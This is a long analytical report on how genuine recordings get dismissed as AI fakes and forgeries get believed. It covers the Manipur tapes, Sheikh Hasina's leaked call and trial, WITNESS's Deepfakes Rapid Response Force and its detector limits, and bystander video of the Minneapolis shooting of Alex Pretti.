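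The government's most specific figure, 41 alterations in the long recording, needs the same caution. In court, Bhati attributed it to a doctor at the central forensic laboratory, not to the NFSU. The figure would mean about one alteration every three and a half minutes. Their significance depends on whether they are cuts, inserted words or jumps in volume when somebody moved a phone, which the published accounts of the hearing do not specify. Cuts would be a serious problem for the trust, because it had presented this file as a direct copy of the whole recording.

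Truth Labs' finding that the audio had no breaks does conflict with what the trust's own lawyer later told the judges, that somebody had cut parts out of it. Truth Labs most likely missed the cuts, possibly because it attributed the changes in background sound to a moving phone. That is a reason to discount its opinion on editing, but it matters less for the voice comparison, which relied on words that were still in the recording.

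AI has played only a small part in the dispute. In its affidavit of November 2025, the trust complained that the NFSU had declared the clips "tampered" or "AI-generated", but the passage the judge read out mentioned only modification and tampering, and the March 2026 report found no sign of AI. Experts can mistake splicing for AI synthesis, or the reverse, because both can make speech sound unnatural. Full Fact's *Audio clip of Joe Biden saying he ‘removed Imran Khan from power’* describes a false clip that one group of specialists thought was probably spliced, while the detection researcher Hany Farid concluded that AI had generated it.

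### Why a leaker cuts the file

Bhushan told the court that the recording came from one of several Meitei leaders who met Singh. The man had recorded everything on his phone and then cut out his own voice, reducing 54 minutes to 48. If the full version came out, Bhushan said, "they will be able to identify him", and the man would be in "the line of fire".

There was evidence for that fear. The Wire reported that on 19 August 2024, hours after it published its main reports, the state government warned that "anybody without exception shall be prosecuted" for spreading the clips. It also described threats from Singh's brother and from the founder of Arambai Tenggol, an armed Meitei group. One post read, "We need to find the Meitei traitors who sold us out". The Wire took the threats as a sign that people close to Singh believed the tapes were real. The threats are suggestive, since a recording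 forged from scratch would not need an insider to leak it, but the people posting may not have known what happened in the meeting.

Cutting out his own voice protected the man but damaged his evidence. It left signs of editing, so Singh's side could truthfully say that the file was altered, which sounds much like "doctored". It also removed context. In part of the recording, the speaker repeats what Shah had supposedly told him, and a missing question or interruption could change how a listener understands that passage. Indian courts have long worried about such edits. In *Ram Singh v. Col. Ram Singh* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the party relying on a tape must rule out the possibility of tampering or partial erasure.

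Withholding the phone also made the recording harder to authenticate. An examiner who has the phone can check when it created the file and whether the file looks like others from the same app, but can learn much less from a copy on a USB drive. But a phone also holds its owner's contacts, messages and photographs, so handing it over would identify him at once.

The trust also changed its account of the file. In early April it said the uncut recording was 54 minutes long, and by the end of the month it said 146. There may be an innocent reason, since Bhushan was passing on what an intermediary told him, and the 54 minutes may have been an earlier extract. An opponent will still ask which version was the original. Bhushan said the man who made the recording had cut it, while the trust's affidavit said the commission of inquiry had removed portions to protect somebody before a shorter version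 went to Truth Labs.

A neutral examiner could have reduced the conflict by copying the one file from the phone under the court's supervision and certifying that it matched. The order of 30 April was riskier for the source because it told the trust to give the longer recording to "the other side", which would forward it to the laboratory. If the file is what Bhushan says it is, the governments the man was hiding from now have a recording of his voice. Reports of the case have not named him or said whether anyone has identified him.

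One judge also asked what a private conversation recorded without consent was worth as evidence. A whistleblower can rarely record a powerful person any other way.

### Whose laboratory to trust

Neither laboratory looked independent to the other side. Truth Labs was working for the trust. It says that the Supreme Court, several high courts and India's federal investigators have used its reports in other cases. The NFSU is a government institution, and the recording concerned a politician from the party in power. When Bhushan told the court that Truth Labs had a credible record, a judge answered that the NFSU was "supposed to be the premier forensic lab". Bhushan replied that it was a government laboratory. EastMojo (2025), a news site covering the region, reported that the judge thought the NFSU's findings should be trusted.

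There is no public evidence that the NFSU distorted its results. Its finding that nobody had used AI helped the trust, and an examiner may reasonably refuse to compare voices in a degraded copy. The stronger objection is that the police force that chose the four short clips had answered to Singh until he resigned six months earlier. Even an honest laboratory cannot use four fragments to check whether a 48-minute recording is continuous.

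The two sides also disputed the choice of comparison samples. Bhati said the samples came from the trust, but Bhushan said the trust had supplied only YouTube clips and the government had obtained the Doordarshan ones. In April 2026 the judges raised an obvious solution, asking whether Singh could visit the laboratory and give a voice sample, as Bakshi (2026) reported in *Should Biren Singh Be Asked To Give Voice Sample?*. Their next order relied on existing recordings instead. The leaker had to give up at least much of his anonymity before anyone required Singh to give a voice sample.

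### What became of the allegation

The trust argues that the court has asked its questions in the wrong order. Investigators can question everyone who was at the meeting, examine visitor logs and seize phones, while a charity can only hire a laboratory. The trust wants a special team to open a case based on the recording and the Truth Labs report, and to close it if the team finds nothing. The government has replied that the trust should have gone to the state's High Court first. It also said that Manipur was now peaceful and the judges should not "meddle with that".

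The trust has the stronger argument. Requiring proof that a recording is genuine before anyone investigates it rewards whoever denies it, because officials hold most of the evidence that would prove it genuine. Investigating without that proof carries a real danger, since a forger could start a criminal inquiry into any politician by leaking an anonymous file. But other evidence supported the Manipur recording, including a partial voice match and several people who described the same meeting. Courts can accept leaked recordings of powerful people, as one in Bangladesh did with a call by the former prime minister Sheikh Hasina.

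Singh resigned on 9 February 2025, six days after the Supreme Court asked for the first government report. His party was divided and he faced pressure over the violence, so the tapes may have had little to do with it. In October 2026 he accused colleagues of conspiring with the opposition Congress party to remove him, according to Outlook India's *BJP Leaders Conspired Against Me With Congress* (2026). More than two years after the leak, no court had ruled on whether the recording was genuine and the independent investigation had not begun, which helped Singh nearly as much as a ruling in his favour would have.

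### Two clips from Tamil Nadu

In April 2023, a year before the Manipur leak, the head of the BJP in the southern state of Tamil Nadu released two short clips said to be of Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, the state's finance minister and a member of a rival party. In the first, which was noisy, he seemed to accuse people in his own party of illegally amassing about $3.6 billion. In the second, which was much clearer, he seemed to criticise his party and praise the BJP. He denied both and called the first fabricated and machine-generated.

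The news site Rest of World had independent experts examine the clips. They agreed that the second was authentic but could not reach a firm conclusion about the first, which was poor in quality and might have been tampered with. His denial therefore appears to have been false for the second clip and remains unresolved for the first. As in Manipur, the poorer-quality audio was easier to deny.

The experts' findings appeared in July 2023. By then the chief minister had moved Thiaga Rajan from the finance ministry to the less powerful information technology portfolio.

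## Sheikh Hasina's recorded call: a leaked order accepted in court

The recording of Sheikh Hasina came out after she had fallen from power in Bangladesh, whereas the Manipur recording leaked while the politician it seemed to incriminate was still in office. A court relied on the Hasina recording eight months after its release. The call dates from 18 July 2024, when students were protesting against a quota of government jobs for relatives of veterans. In it Hasina, then prime minister, says she has authorised security forces to "use lethal weapons" and that "wherever they find [them], they will shoot". According to UN investigators, up to 1,400 people died that summer. Hasina fled to India on 5 August, and an interim government took over.

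It is unclear who put the call online in March 2025. The BBC published the results of its checks that July in *Ex-Bangladesh leader authorised deadly crackdown, leaked audio suggests* (2025), which described the other speaker as an unidentified senior official. Later that month, Al Jazeera's *‘Shoot them’* (2025) named him as Sheikh Fazle Noor Taposh, a relative of Hasina and mayor of southern Dhaka.

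### What Earshot's tests ruled out

The BBC gave the leaked audio to Earshot, a group of audio forensics specialists. Earshot found no evidence that anyone had edited the speech and thought it highly unlikely that software had generated it.

Earshot also concluded that the call had probably been playing on a speaker in a room while another device recorded it, because the voices had the limited frequency range typical of a phone line but the recording also contained background sounds. That would fit an insider who could listen to the call but could not safely copy the file. It also makes the clip unlikely to have come straight out of a voice generator. But a forger could also have played a fake call through a speaker, and the poorer sound would help hide traces of the forgery.

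This finding also weakens the evidence from mains hum. Earshot detected the hum throughout the recording, which the BBC described as an indicator that nobody had manipulated the audio. But phone lines carry little sound that low, so most of the hum probably came from the room where the speaker was playing. If so, the unbroken hum shows only that nobody cut the copy, and somebody could have edited the call before playing it.

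The noise floor, the level of background sound beneath the speech, is better evidence about the call itself. It tends to jump wherever a forger has joined sentences from different calls. Earshot found it consistent, which makes crude splicing unlikely, although noise from the room where the recording was played could hide a small jump.

Earshot also studied the rhythm, intonation and breath sounds. Older voice generators often spaced words too evenly, and left out breaths or put them where a speaker would not need air. Earshot found none of these faults. The natural intonation also counts against splicing, since sentences taken from different conversations rarely flow into each other. But better generators imitate breathing well, and a phone line followed by a loudspeaker removes much of the fine detail an examiner would check for signs of synthesis, so "highly unlikely" is about as strong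 a conclusion as such a copy allows.

None of these tests can show what came before or after the clip, because trimming the ends of a recording leaves no join. Hasina's party complained that the BBC's audio lasted less than ten seconds. The rest of the call would answer that complaint, and The Daily Star's *July uprising* states that the newspaper, one of Bangladesh's largest, has the full recording.

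### The voice match and the state's own archive

The Criminal Investigation Department of the Bangladesh police compared the voice with known recordings of Hasina and reported a match. The match makes it unlikely that the speaker was another official or a mimic, but the voice could still be a clone. Press accounts of the police testimony give no likelihood ratio. The police also matched the second voice to Taposh, so a forger would have had to clone both sides of the conversation.

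The file's history was stronger evidence than any of this. A state agency, the National Telecommunications Monitoring Centre, had been recording the prime minister's calls. Investigators seized 69 clips from the agency on 23 December 2024, more than two months before the leak, along with the call records of three of Hasina's mobile numbers, according to digibanglatech.news' *Audio Allegations* (2025). So the prosecutors did not depend on the copy that Earshot tested.

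The Daily Star also checked the phone numbers. Official documents showed that the number receiving the call belonged to the Prime Minister's Office, and Hasina had used it since at least 2019. Taposh's number appeared in a 2021 government telephone guide. Call records show when two phones were connected but not what anybody said. Still, if the call took place, a forger would have had to replace its contents in the state's archive. The only people in a position to do that in December 2024 worked for the government that had replaced Hasina's, and a determined defence lawyer would have asked who had access to the archive.

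Hasina apparently knew that the agency was listening. Tajul Islam, then the chief prosecutor, told Al Jazeera that when people warned her not to discuss something by phone, she said she knew about the recording and it was "no problem".

### The party's denials

Her party, the Awami League, gave several answers within weeks. It told the BBC that it could not confirm whether the tape was authentic, and that the tape showed no "unlawful intention". In *How the BBC lied to readers about controversial prosecutors* (2025), the party called the clip fabricated and accused a prosecutor of supplying it. It then told Al Jazeera that the recording was "cherry-picked, doctored or both", and that Hasina had never used the phrase "lethal weapons".

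Hasina's son, Sajeeb Wazed Joy, attacked the BBC's report as distorted. According to Tanvir Hasan Zoha, an investigator and prosecutor in the case, Joy also wrote on Facebook that the audio dated from the 2016 attack on the Holey Artisan café in Dhaka, then deleted the post. Zoha, interviewed in digibanglatech.news' *How Digital Evidence Proved the July Uprising War-Crimes Case*, treats the deletion as an admission. That inference is too strong, since people delete posts for many reasons. But if Joy did write the post, he accepted that the voice was his mother's, which contradicts the party's claim that the recording was fabricated.

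The party was warning about a real danger. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026) describes deepfake videos that showed Hasina making statements from exile that she never made. A voter who had seen one had some reason to be unsure whether the call was authentic.

Amir Hossain, a state-appointed lawyer who had no contact with Hasina, made the denial in court, according to *Bangladesh recordings suggest ex-PM ordered deadly crackdown* (2025). In August 2025 he said that AI had produced the video of police killing Abu Sayed, a student whose death on 16 July 2024 spread the protests (The Daily Observer's *Hasina's lawyer claims Abu Sayeed killing video was AI-generated* (2025)). The witness he was questioning rejected this. In September a police expert testified that Hasina's voice matched the one on calls with a political ally,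 and Hossain said that those recordings were AI-generated too (The Daily Star's *‘Kneel and fire below the waist’* (2025)). The journalist David Bergman, who has followed the tribunal for years, points out in Prothom Alo's *Sheikh Hasina trial* that Hossain had not arranged any independent tests.

### The verdict and the call the judges misread

Hasina's own government had set up the International Crimes Tribunal in 2009 to try crimes from the 1971 war of independence. On 24 September 2025 the judges heard recordings of four of her calls in a session broadcast live. The police chief during the uprising, Chowdhury Abdullah Al-Mamun, pleaded guilty and testified that she had given the order to use lethal weapons. He had a reason to help the prosecution, but he was also one of the few people who would have received such an order. On 17 November 2025 the tribunal sentenced Hasina and her home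 minister to death for crimes against humanity, and Al-Mamun to five years in prison.

Human Rights Watch (2025) questioned whether the trial was fair, citing the rights to present a defence, question witnesses and choose a lawyer, and said the death sentences made these concerns more serious. Tajul Islam insisted that the trial was fair, Michigan Public (2025) reported. According to The Financial Express' *‘Hasina ordered firing from helicopter’*, Zoha seized the clips, belonged to the prosecution team and gave the judges his expert opinion that the voice was Hasina's. This overlap between the roles of investigator, prosecutor and expert would trouble most courts.

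Bergman's criticism concerns a different call, which Hasina made to the vice-chancellor of Dhaka University on the evening of 14 July 2024. The police laboratory also found that recording authentic. The judges held that the call made it "crystal clear" that she had ordered the killing of students. In Prothom Alo's *Full ICT Tribunal judgment raises more questions about Hasina-Maksud conversation*, Bergman shows that much of this finding depends on one Bengali phrase, which can mean "I have told them", "I have already said" or "I have already ordered". The judgment translates the phrase as "I have told you" in its transcript but as an order in its findings.

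Hasina was comparing the students to war criminals whom courts had sentenced to hang, which is violent language but not obviously an instruction to shoot. The prosecution named nobody who had received an order to kill on 14 July, and Al-Mamun mentioned no such order. Whether she was ordering killings that day matters because the tribunal's first charge, for which she received a life sentence, covers the killing of Abu Sayed two days later. Bergman considers the order of 18 July well supported.

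A better lawyer would have made this argument. By claiming that AI had made the calls, Hossain disputed the prosecution's strongest point and left the judges' weakest inference unchallenged. Lawyers can argue both that a recording is fake and that it does not mean what the other side claims, but the second argument takes preparation, while anyone can blame AI without any. The deepfake defence probably hurt Hasina.

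The former law minister and a former adviser to Hasina asked for foreign experts to examine a recorded phone call in their own case. The tribunal refused in January 2026, saying there was no scope for such testing at that stage, according to The Business Standard's *ICT rejects Anisul-Salman's plea to test call recordings by foreign experts*. If the recording is genuine, a test would have taken the prosecution some time but removed a ground for complaint.

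### After the verdict

Hasina missed the 30-day limit for an appeal. The prosecution has appealed to turn her life sentence into another death sentence, but the court has not set a hearing date, although the law requires a decision within 60 days (*Appeal unheard, extradition stuck a year after Sheikh Hasina’s death sentence*, 2026). In November 2026 the chief prosecutor ruled out a retrial. Outlook India's *Sheikh Hasina Extradition* (2026) reported that India had not decided whether to extradite her. As a result, no appeal court has heard an argument on her behalf about the recordings.

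She may still be able to make one in person. On 3 December her spokesman said she would return to Bangladesh before the end of the month "by any means" (Hürriyet Daily News' *Hasina will return to Bangladesh ‘by any means’*), even though a prosecutor had said the state would execute her if she did.

### Why the proof held

More than one examiner supported the prosecution, though perhaps fewer than the headlines suggest. Besides Earshot and the police, Tech Global Institute, a technology non-profit consulted by The Daily Star, judged the call authentic. Al Jazeera reported that audio experts had checked its recordings for AI manipulation but did not name them. Zoha says that the BBC and Al Jazeera used Earshot and Tech Global, so Al Jazeera's check may not be a separate one. Even so, Earshot and Tech Global are both outside the prosecution, and their agreement with the police is stronger evidence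 than a second opinion from another state laboratory.

Events also support the recording, because they match particular things Hasina says in it. Police documents seen by the BBC show that officers used military-grade rifles across Dhaka in the days after the call. Hasina also talks about using helicopters, and a hospital doctor told Al Jazeera that somebody had fired from a helicopter at the hospital's entrance. The security forces were denying at the time that they had shot from the air.

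The death toll is weaker corroboration than it looks, because it proves that security forces shot people but not that Hasina told them to. The Daily Star (2025) counted a rise from six deaths to 66 between 16 and 19 July and attributed it to her instructions. But the call took place on the night of the 18th, and Dhaka's police commissioner had already told officers by radio on the 17th to kneel and "fire below the waist". Hasina says on the call that she has already given her instructions, so the dates are compatible with the newspaper's account.

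The last reason the recording was accepted is that the state wanted to prove it genuine. The state opened the archive, its police ran the voice match, and its prosecutors offered a former police chief a reason to talk. The same motivation would be dangerous if a recording were forged. The tribunal relied on the prosecution's own expert, and the defence lawyer had commissioned no tests, so the tribunal might easily have accepted a good fake. The examinations by Earshot and Tech Global are the main reason to think that it didn't, but a defendant can't count on foreign journalists to pay for one.

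The prosecutors have accepted as genuine one recording that embarrassed them. In 2026 two news organisations published audio of a tribunal prosecutor apparently asking an accused man's family for 10 million taka in exchange for bail. The chief prosecutor said his office had found the voice genuine, according to Prothom Alo's *Audio of prosecutor demanding Tk 10m is ‘genuine’*.

### If Hasina had stayed in office

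If Hasina had stayed in power through the protests, the monitoring centre would still have answered to her government, and nobody would have seized its clips or call records. The police laboratory would have worked for the person whose voice it was testing, and Al-Mamun would probably still have been running the police. A leak might have happened anyway, as it did in Manipur, but whoever made the copy would have been in far more danger.

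Her government's handling of Abu Sayed's death suggests how it would have treated the recording. Dr Rajibul Islam told Al Jazeera that police made him change the post-mortem report five times to remove mention of multiple bullet wounds. They wanted it to say that stones had killed Sayed, although people had already seen the video of the shooting. When Hasina then promised the family justice at a televised event, his sister replied that the video showed the police shooting him and asked what there was to investigate.

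If Hasina had not lost power, Earshot could have run the same tests on the same copy and reached the same conclusion, and the BBC could have published it. Her party could then have called the audio doctored, as it did from exile. Her opponents would have had no archive, no police witness and probably no court willing to hear them. Most Bangladeshis might have believed the recording anyway, but she would have remained prime minister.

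## WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force: checking footage from conflicts and protests

The BBC could ask Earshot to test the Hasina call, but a small newsroom in Ghana or a fact-checker covering Sudan often has nobody to ask, and a politician who calls a recording fake may be counting on that. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that has helped people document abuses on video for more than thirty years, set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force for such newsrooms and fact-checkers in March 2023. The force sends disputed files to specialists and returns an explanation that a reporter can use.

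### Who sends files and who examines them

The Force takes files from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups, so a protester with a disputed video has to get one of them to submit it. The examiners are experts in media forensics and AI-generated media. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes* reports that the network had about 40 researchers and commercial specialists during the pilot and analysed dozens of clips.

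WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* promises "timely" analysis but sets no deadline. WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* (2025) covers roughly the force's first two years in percentages without giving a total, so its figures could come from only a few dozen cases. Audio made up 64% of the files, video 31% and images 5%. Partners in Africa sent 30% of the cases, those in Asia and Europe 28% each, and those in Latin America 14%. In 36% of cases, some of the most advanced detection tools available failed to give a reliable result.

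It is harder to say how many of the files were genuine recordings that somebody had called fake. Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025) report that a third of the cases sent to the Force in 2024 involved politicians who falsely claimed that authentic material was AI-generated. WITNESS's *Submission to the Oversight Board* (December 2025), written for the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, reports that people had publicly dismissed about a third of the genuine videos in recent cases as AI. That figure leaves out audio, which is most of the Force's work, and counts dismissals by anybody, not only politicians. Neither figure shows how common false denials are in general, because nobody sends the Force a recording that everyone accepts.

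### A campaign promise in Ghana

During Ghana's 2024 election campaign, Matthew Opoku Prempeh, the ruling party's candidate for vice-president, told small-scale miners that the government would return all the excavators it had seized from them. Illegal mining has badly damaged Ghana's forests and rivers. A clip of his promise spread within minutes, and his campaign team called it doctored.

The television station GHOne first tried to check the speech against the signing of the interpreter who had stood on stage with him, but two other interpreters disagreed about what the signing meant. Journalists then compared videos filmed from different angles and found the same words in each. The campaign still maintained that the footage was fake, so the journalists sent it to the Force.

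Four teams examined the footage, and none found evidence of AI manipulation. Two of them ran detection software, but the teams relied mainly on the limits of AI at the time, which they said could not produce a full-body fake from several angles with synchronized lips, sound and gestures. Better video generators have since weakened that argument. The separate recordings are more durable evidence, because a forger would have had to make several fakes that agreed with each other and get different people to post them.

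According to Agunwa and Cobbinah, the campaign had no answer to the findings. Cobbinah is an editor at GHOne's parent company, so this is partly the newsroom's own account. The party lost the election, though nobody has shown that the video affected the result. Rebutting the campaign's one-statement denial took work by several newsrooms and four forensic teams.

Denials became routine during that campaign. Media houses had been stamping "FAKE NEWS" on forged graphics that carried their logos, and party supporters began putting the same stamp on true reports they disliked. GHOne responded by attaching audio of the politicians' words to its graphics.

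### A real strike and an uncertain video

In June 2025, during a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, Iranian state media released a video of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tehran, showing wrecked cars, burst water pipes and casualties. WITNESS staff describe the dispute over the video in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions. Here's how journalists should adapt*. OSINT, or open-source intelligence, means investigating with publicly available material.

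The clip that reached the Force was a recording of a monitor playing security camera footage. Re-recording had stripped the original metadata and hidden many of the traces that detectors look for. Several online investigators and forensic experts judged the video genuine after matching its buildings to a known place and comparing it with other verified footage. One worked out the exact coordinates of two impacts. But specialists who used AI detection tools noticed blurring in parts of the frame, which can be a sign of inpainting, where software fills in or replaces part of a picture. They also thought the blast affected motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally, and the case remains unsolved.

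The buildings match a real street, but footage of that street could still have been altered. The blurring is weak evidence of alteration, because filming a monitor and compressing the result can both blur a picture. Many detectors look for faults in faces, so they are of little use on an explosion. Examiners needed the original file, but if it survived, it was probably on a recorder in Tehran.

Nobody disputes that the strike happened or that it hurt civilians, but anyone who wants to cast doubt on the casualties can now quote experts who doubted the video.

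Another video from the same war showed the opposite problem. Israel's foreign minister shared a clip that appeared to show a precise strike on the gates of Evin prison in Tehran, and reputable news outlets reported it as real. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes evidence of manipulation, including still images of the gates from a 2021 article, and the Force's analysis supported that finding. Israel had bombed the prison, killing prisoners, visitors and people nearby, but a careless reader who learned that the video was fake might have concluded that the attack never happened.

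### Radio traffic, Khmer and darker skin

In another case, a leaked recording of walkie-talkie traffic from Sudan's civil war seemed to capture military leaders ordering attacks on civilians. Detection software could not analyse it reliably because radio carries a different range of frequencies from the speech the software was trained on. The analysts reported low confidence and gave no verdict. In Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?*, Sam Gregory, then WITNESS's executive director, says they were "unable to prove whether it was real or false".

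Giving no verdict was better than guessing, but the lack of a verdict helped whoever gave the order if the recording was genuine, and left the officers unable to clear themselves if it was forged. Soldiers who heard the transmission could say whether it was real, but doing so might endanger them.

Language can also limit both detection tools and human examiners. In Cambodia, somebody leaked audio in which a former prime minister supposedly ordered an assassination, and some tools could not analyse it because they did not support Khmer (anlen, 2025, *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media*). Some of the Force's experts say in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) that they did not know the local language and had to trust the software, so they could not tell when it was wrong.

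The Force has sometimes worked around these limits. In one Bolivian case, a native Spanish-speaking linguist studied the rhythm and grammar of a supposed recording of former president Evo Morales and helped confirm that it was authentic. In another, examiners cloned the voice of businessman Marcelo Claure and compared the clone with the disputed audio. This method requires a lot of genuine recorded speech from the speaker, which a local official or village witness is unlikely to have online.

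Skin colour also affects some results. Force experts warned that heavy compression and darker skin could together mislead detectors examining a video of a former president of Ghana. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) reports that specialists found popular training collections consisted largely of white faces, and that detectors were more likely to label videos of people who are not white as fake. A detector with that bias would support more false denials in Ghana than in Norway.

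### What a useful detector would do

WITNESS used these cases to develop TRIED (Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection), a checklist of questions for people who build, buy or regulate detectors. WITNESS calls it a benchmark, but it has no score.

The questions cover six areas. A detector should work on the compressed, noisy files that people share, and it should explain its result, including where in the file it found a problem. Its intended users should be able to afford and understand it. It should perform equally well across languages and groups of people. Its developers should keep it up to date and withdraw it when they stop updating it. Finally, investigators should use it alongside other evidence.

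These aims can conflict. Explaining exactly how a detector works helps reporters defend its results but also helps forgers evade it. A free detector reaches more newsrooms, but if it is inaccurate, it also spreads errors faster. In Mexico, journalists gave several public tools an original photograph and a deepfake made from it, and one tool labelled the original as manipulated. The Force's experts, using better tools, identified the fake.

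No published test appears to score detectors on the whole checklist, and the closest recent evidence covers only performance. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events* (2026) includes a test on 633 AI-generated videos chosen because they had fooled human reviewers, each paired with a matching genuine video. It measures how often a detector rates a fake as more suspicious than a genuine video. Seven conventional detectors averaged 47.5%, slightly below the 50% expected from chance.

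At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine videos, the detectors caught 4.4% of the fakes. A flag at that setting is useless to a journalist, because the detectors flag genuine videos about as often as fakes. On a wider set of videos that had not been selected for fooling people, the detectors scored slightly higher but still no better than chance. Newer systems built on large AI models behaved differently but did not prove reliable on these videos either.

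### Genuine images that people called AI

A wrong detection result can hide an abuse as well as protect a liar. In March 2021, after Myanmar's army seized power, military television broadcast a video of Phyo Min Thein, the detained former chief minister of Yangon, accusing Aung San Suu Kyi of corruption. The picture and sound were odd, and online detectors labelled the video a deepfake. WITNESS counts it as an authentic recording. Viewers who trusted the detectors had no reason to ask how the army had made him say it.

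The same can happen in court. In Georgia, a detector flagged a video used as evidence against protesters. The Force's experts traced the result to blurred areas and a red circle drawn to mark an important detail. If nobody had checked, the protesters could have used the scientific-looking result to challenge a video that showed no sign of deception. In other cases the same error would help the police.

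On 1 March 2026, during another war in Iran, the photojournalist Erfan Kouchari photographed survivors of a strike on Niloofar Square in eastern Tehran. International newspapers published the pictures. Soon a user of the social network X, who claimed to be a visual effects artist, posted coloured "heatmaps" of the pictures with answers from two chatbots and said the pictures were probably all AI-generated. For *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, anlen and Alimardani (2026) asked two specialists about the heatmaps. Both said the heatmaps did not look like real forensic output, and one thought AI had made them.

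Kouchari posted his original pictures beside the edited versions. The people were in the same positions in both, but he had heavily processed the published versions, which can confuse detection software. He wrote that he didn't expect any proof to satisfy his accusers, and later deleted the post. The best evidence came from another photographer, Hamid Vakili, who had photographed the same scene seconds later from a different position.

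Both men supplied the same photo agency, and Kouchari worked for a news outlet linked to the Iranian state. These ties gave people a reason to distrust him, but they also gave his pictures captions, dates and a distributor. Security forces had killed thousands of Iranian protesters that January, and anlen and Alimardani point out that nobody had a comparable system for documenting those deaths. People who filmed the security forces had to prove by themselves that their recordings were real, while the state had professional photographers to record the damage from foreign bombs.

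About a week after the Niloofar strike, an X account posted a forensic analysis claiming that a New York Times photograph of a crowd in Tehran was fabricated. The account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the buttons around the image. PolitiFact confirmed that the photograph was authentic. The original thread had more than 600,000 views, and the newspaper's explanation changed few minds among Iranians abroad.

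### The prime minister's proof of life

That month Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had trouble persuading people that videos of him were real. Rumours about his whereabouts continued even after a "proof of life" video. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* reports that Grok, X's chatbot, fuelled the rumours by flagging videos of him as deepfakes.

A video can show that someone was alive when it was recorded, but viewers also need to know the date. Kidnappers used to prove the date by including that day's newspaper, but AI can now add one to an old clip. A signature from Netanyahu's office would convince only people who trust that office. He could answer the doubt by meeting reporters from several countries in person, but a prisoner can't, because the people holding him decide who sees him. If his family is unsure whether a video of him is real, they may not know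 whether to keep campaigning for his release.

### Who can use the remedies

Some tools let people who film create evidence of a recording's origin before anyone disputes it. Cameras that sign their files are the best known, but Sony and Leica offer the feature on only a few models, according to Poynter (2026). ProofMode is a free phone app that lets journalists attach similar records. eyeWitness to Atrocities, an app that the International Bar Association launched in 2015, records the time and place of each picture and sends a copy to secure storage, so that lawyers can later show it is unaltered.

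| Remedy | Who can realistically use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signing camera | Professional photographers who own a suitable model | Viewers may distrust the photographer's employer |
| ProofMode or eyeWitness | People who installed the app before filming | The records may help identify the person filming |
| Publishing a hash | Anyone who still has the original file | Forwarding or editing the file changes the hash |
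| The Force | Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups | It may be unable to reach a verdict |

The clearest court success for these apps involved trained investigators. In 2018 a military court in the Democratic Republic of Congo convicted two militia commanders of crimes against humanity, partly on the basis of photographs taken with eyeWitness. The attacks happened in 2012, before the app existed, so the photographs could show only what was left years later. The court also relied on other evidence, so it is unclear how much the app contributed to the conviction. The Force's answers usually appear in news reports, and WITNESS's accounts of the cases above do not credit it with a conviction.

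Someone who sees soldiers shoot a neighbour will film with whatever is already on her phone. Even if she has an app for recording evidence, an internet shutdown may stop her from sending anything. When the Iranian authorities cut the internet on 28 February 2026, connectivity fell to about 1% of its usual level. The app may also give her away if soldiers search her at a checkpoint.

The records can also be dangerous later. Poynter's article, by a fellow at a research lab that works on authenticating digital records, warns that a phone's serial number could endanger a whistleblower. It sensibly recommends letting users choose what to share, but each detail a frightened witness withholds gives the other side something to question. The fellow also hopes that a missing record will one day make audiences suspicious, which would hurt the people with the best reasons not to attach one.

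A published hash reveals nothing about the recording or the person who made it. A witness could give the hash to a lawyer on the day of the killing and keep the file hidden until she was safe. The hash would prove that the file existed on that day, which makes it hard to claim that somebody forged it later in response to an official account, but it could not show that the recording was genuine.

WITNESS helps write the C2PA standard for signing files and campaigns to limit what signed files reveal. It wants these systems to work in repressive countries without tying a recording to its maker's identity. In 2026 it supported a California bill on AI transparency but asked for changes. WITNESS's *Reality Check* describes its efforts to add privacy protections to such laws in the United States.

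Most people will go on filming without any of this, so many disputes will still depend on someone who can examine an ordinary file. After floods killed more than 1,380 people in Nepal in August 2026, fact-checkers found AI-generated videos of the disaster and genuine footage that people had mistaken for AI. In September, before Brazil's October elections, WITNESS opened its first regional Force there, with local fact-checkers and forensic experts, who are more likely to know the language and the politicians. Expanding the original Force depended on money and on how many cases its partners could take, according to WITNESS's *Expression of interest*, a form for people who wanted to join it.

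## The Minneapolis shooting of Alex Pretti: bystander video against an official account

On 24 January 2026, two US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, on a street in Minneapolis. Pretti had been filming immigration agents with his phone, and several bystanders were filming too. Their videos soon contradicted the government's account. Newsrooms could check each video against the others, so nobody had to rely on a service like the one WITNESS runs to decide whether a single clip was genuine.

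The killing took place during Operation Metro Surge, a federal immigration crackdown in Minnesota. Many residents were already watching and recording the agents because an immigration agent had killed Renée Good in the same city seventeen days earlier.

### What officials said and what the videos show

Within hours of the shooting, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes Customs and Border Protection (CBP), said that Pretti had "approached" officers with a handgun and "violently resisted" when they tried to disarm him. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, said he was "brandishing" a weapon and called his actions domestic terrorism, according to OPB's *Internal review contradicts White House narrative of Pretti’s death* (2026). FactCheck.org's *Video Analyses at Odds with DHS Statements on Minneapolis Shooting* (2026) found that the department had offered no evidence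 for some of these statements.

Pretti had a gun and a permit to carry it, but the gun was in a holster at his hip. The videos show him holding a phone in his right hand and standing between an agent and a woman the agent had pushed. The agent pepper-sprayed him, and several agents wrestled him to the ground. One of them took the gun from his hip and moved away with it. About a second later, another agent began shooting. PolitiFact lists six news and investigative organisations, including Reuters, CNN and Bellingcat, whose analyses found that he was holding a phone.

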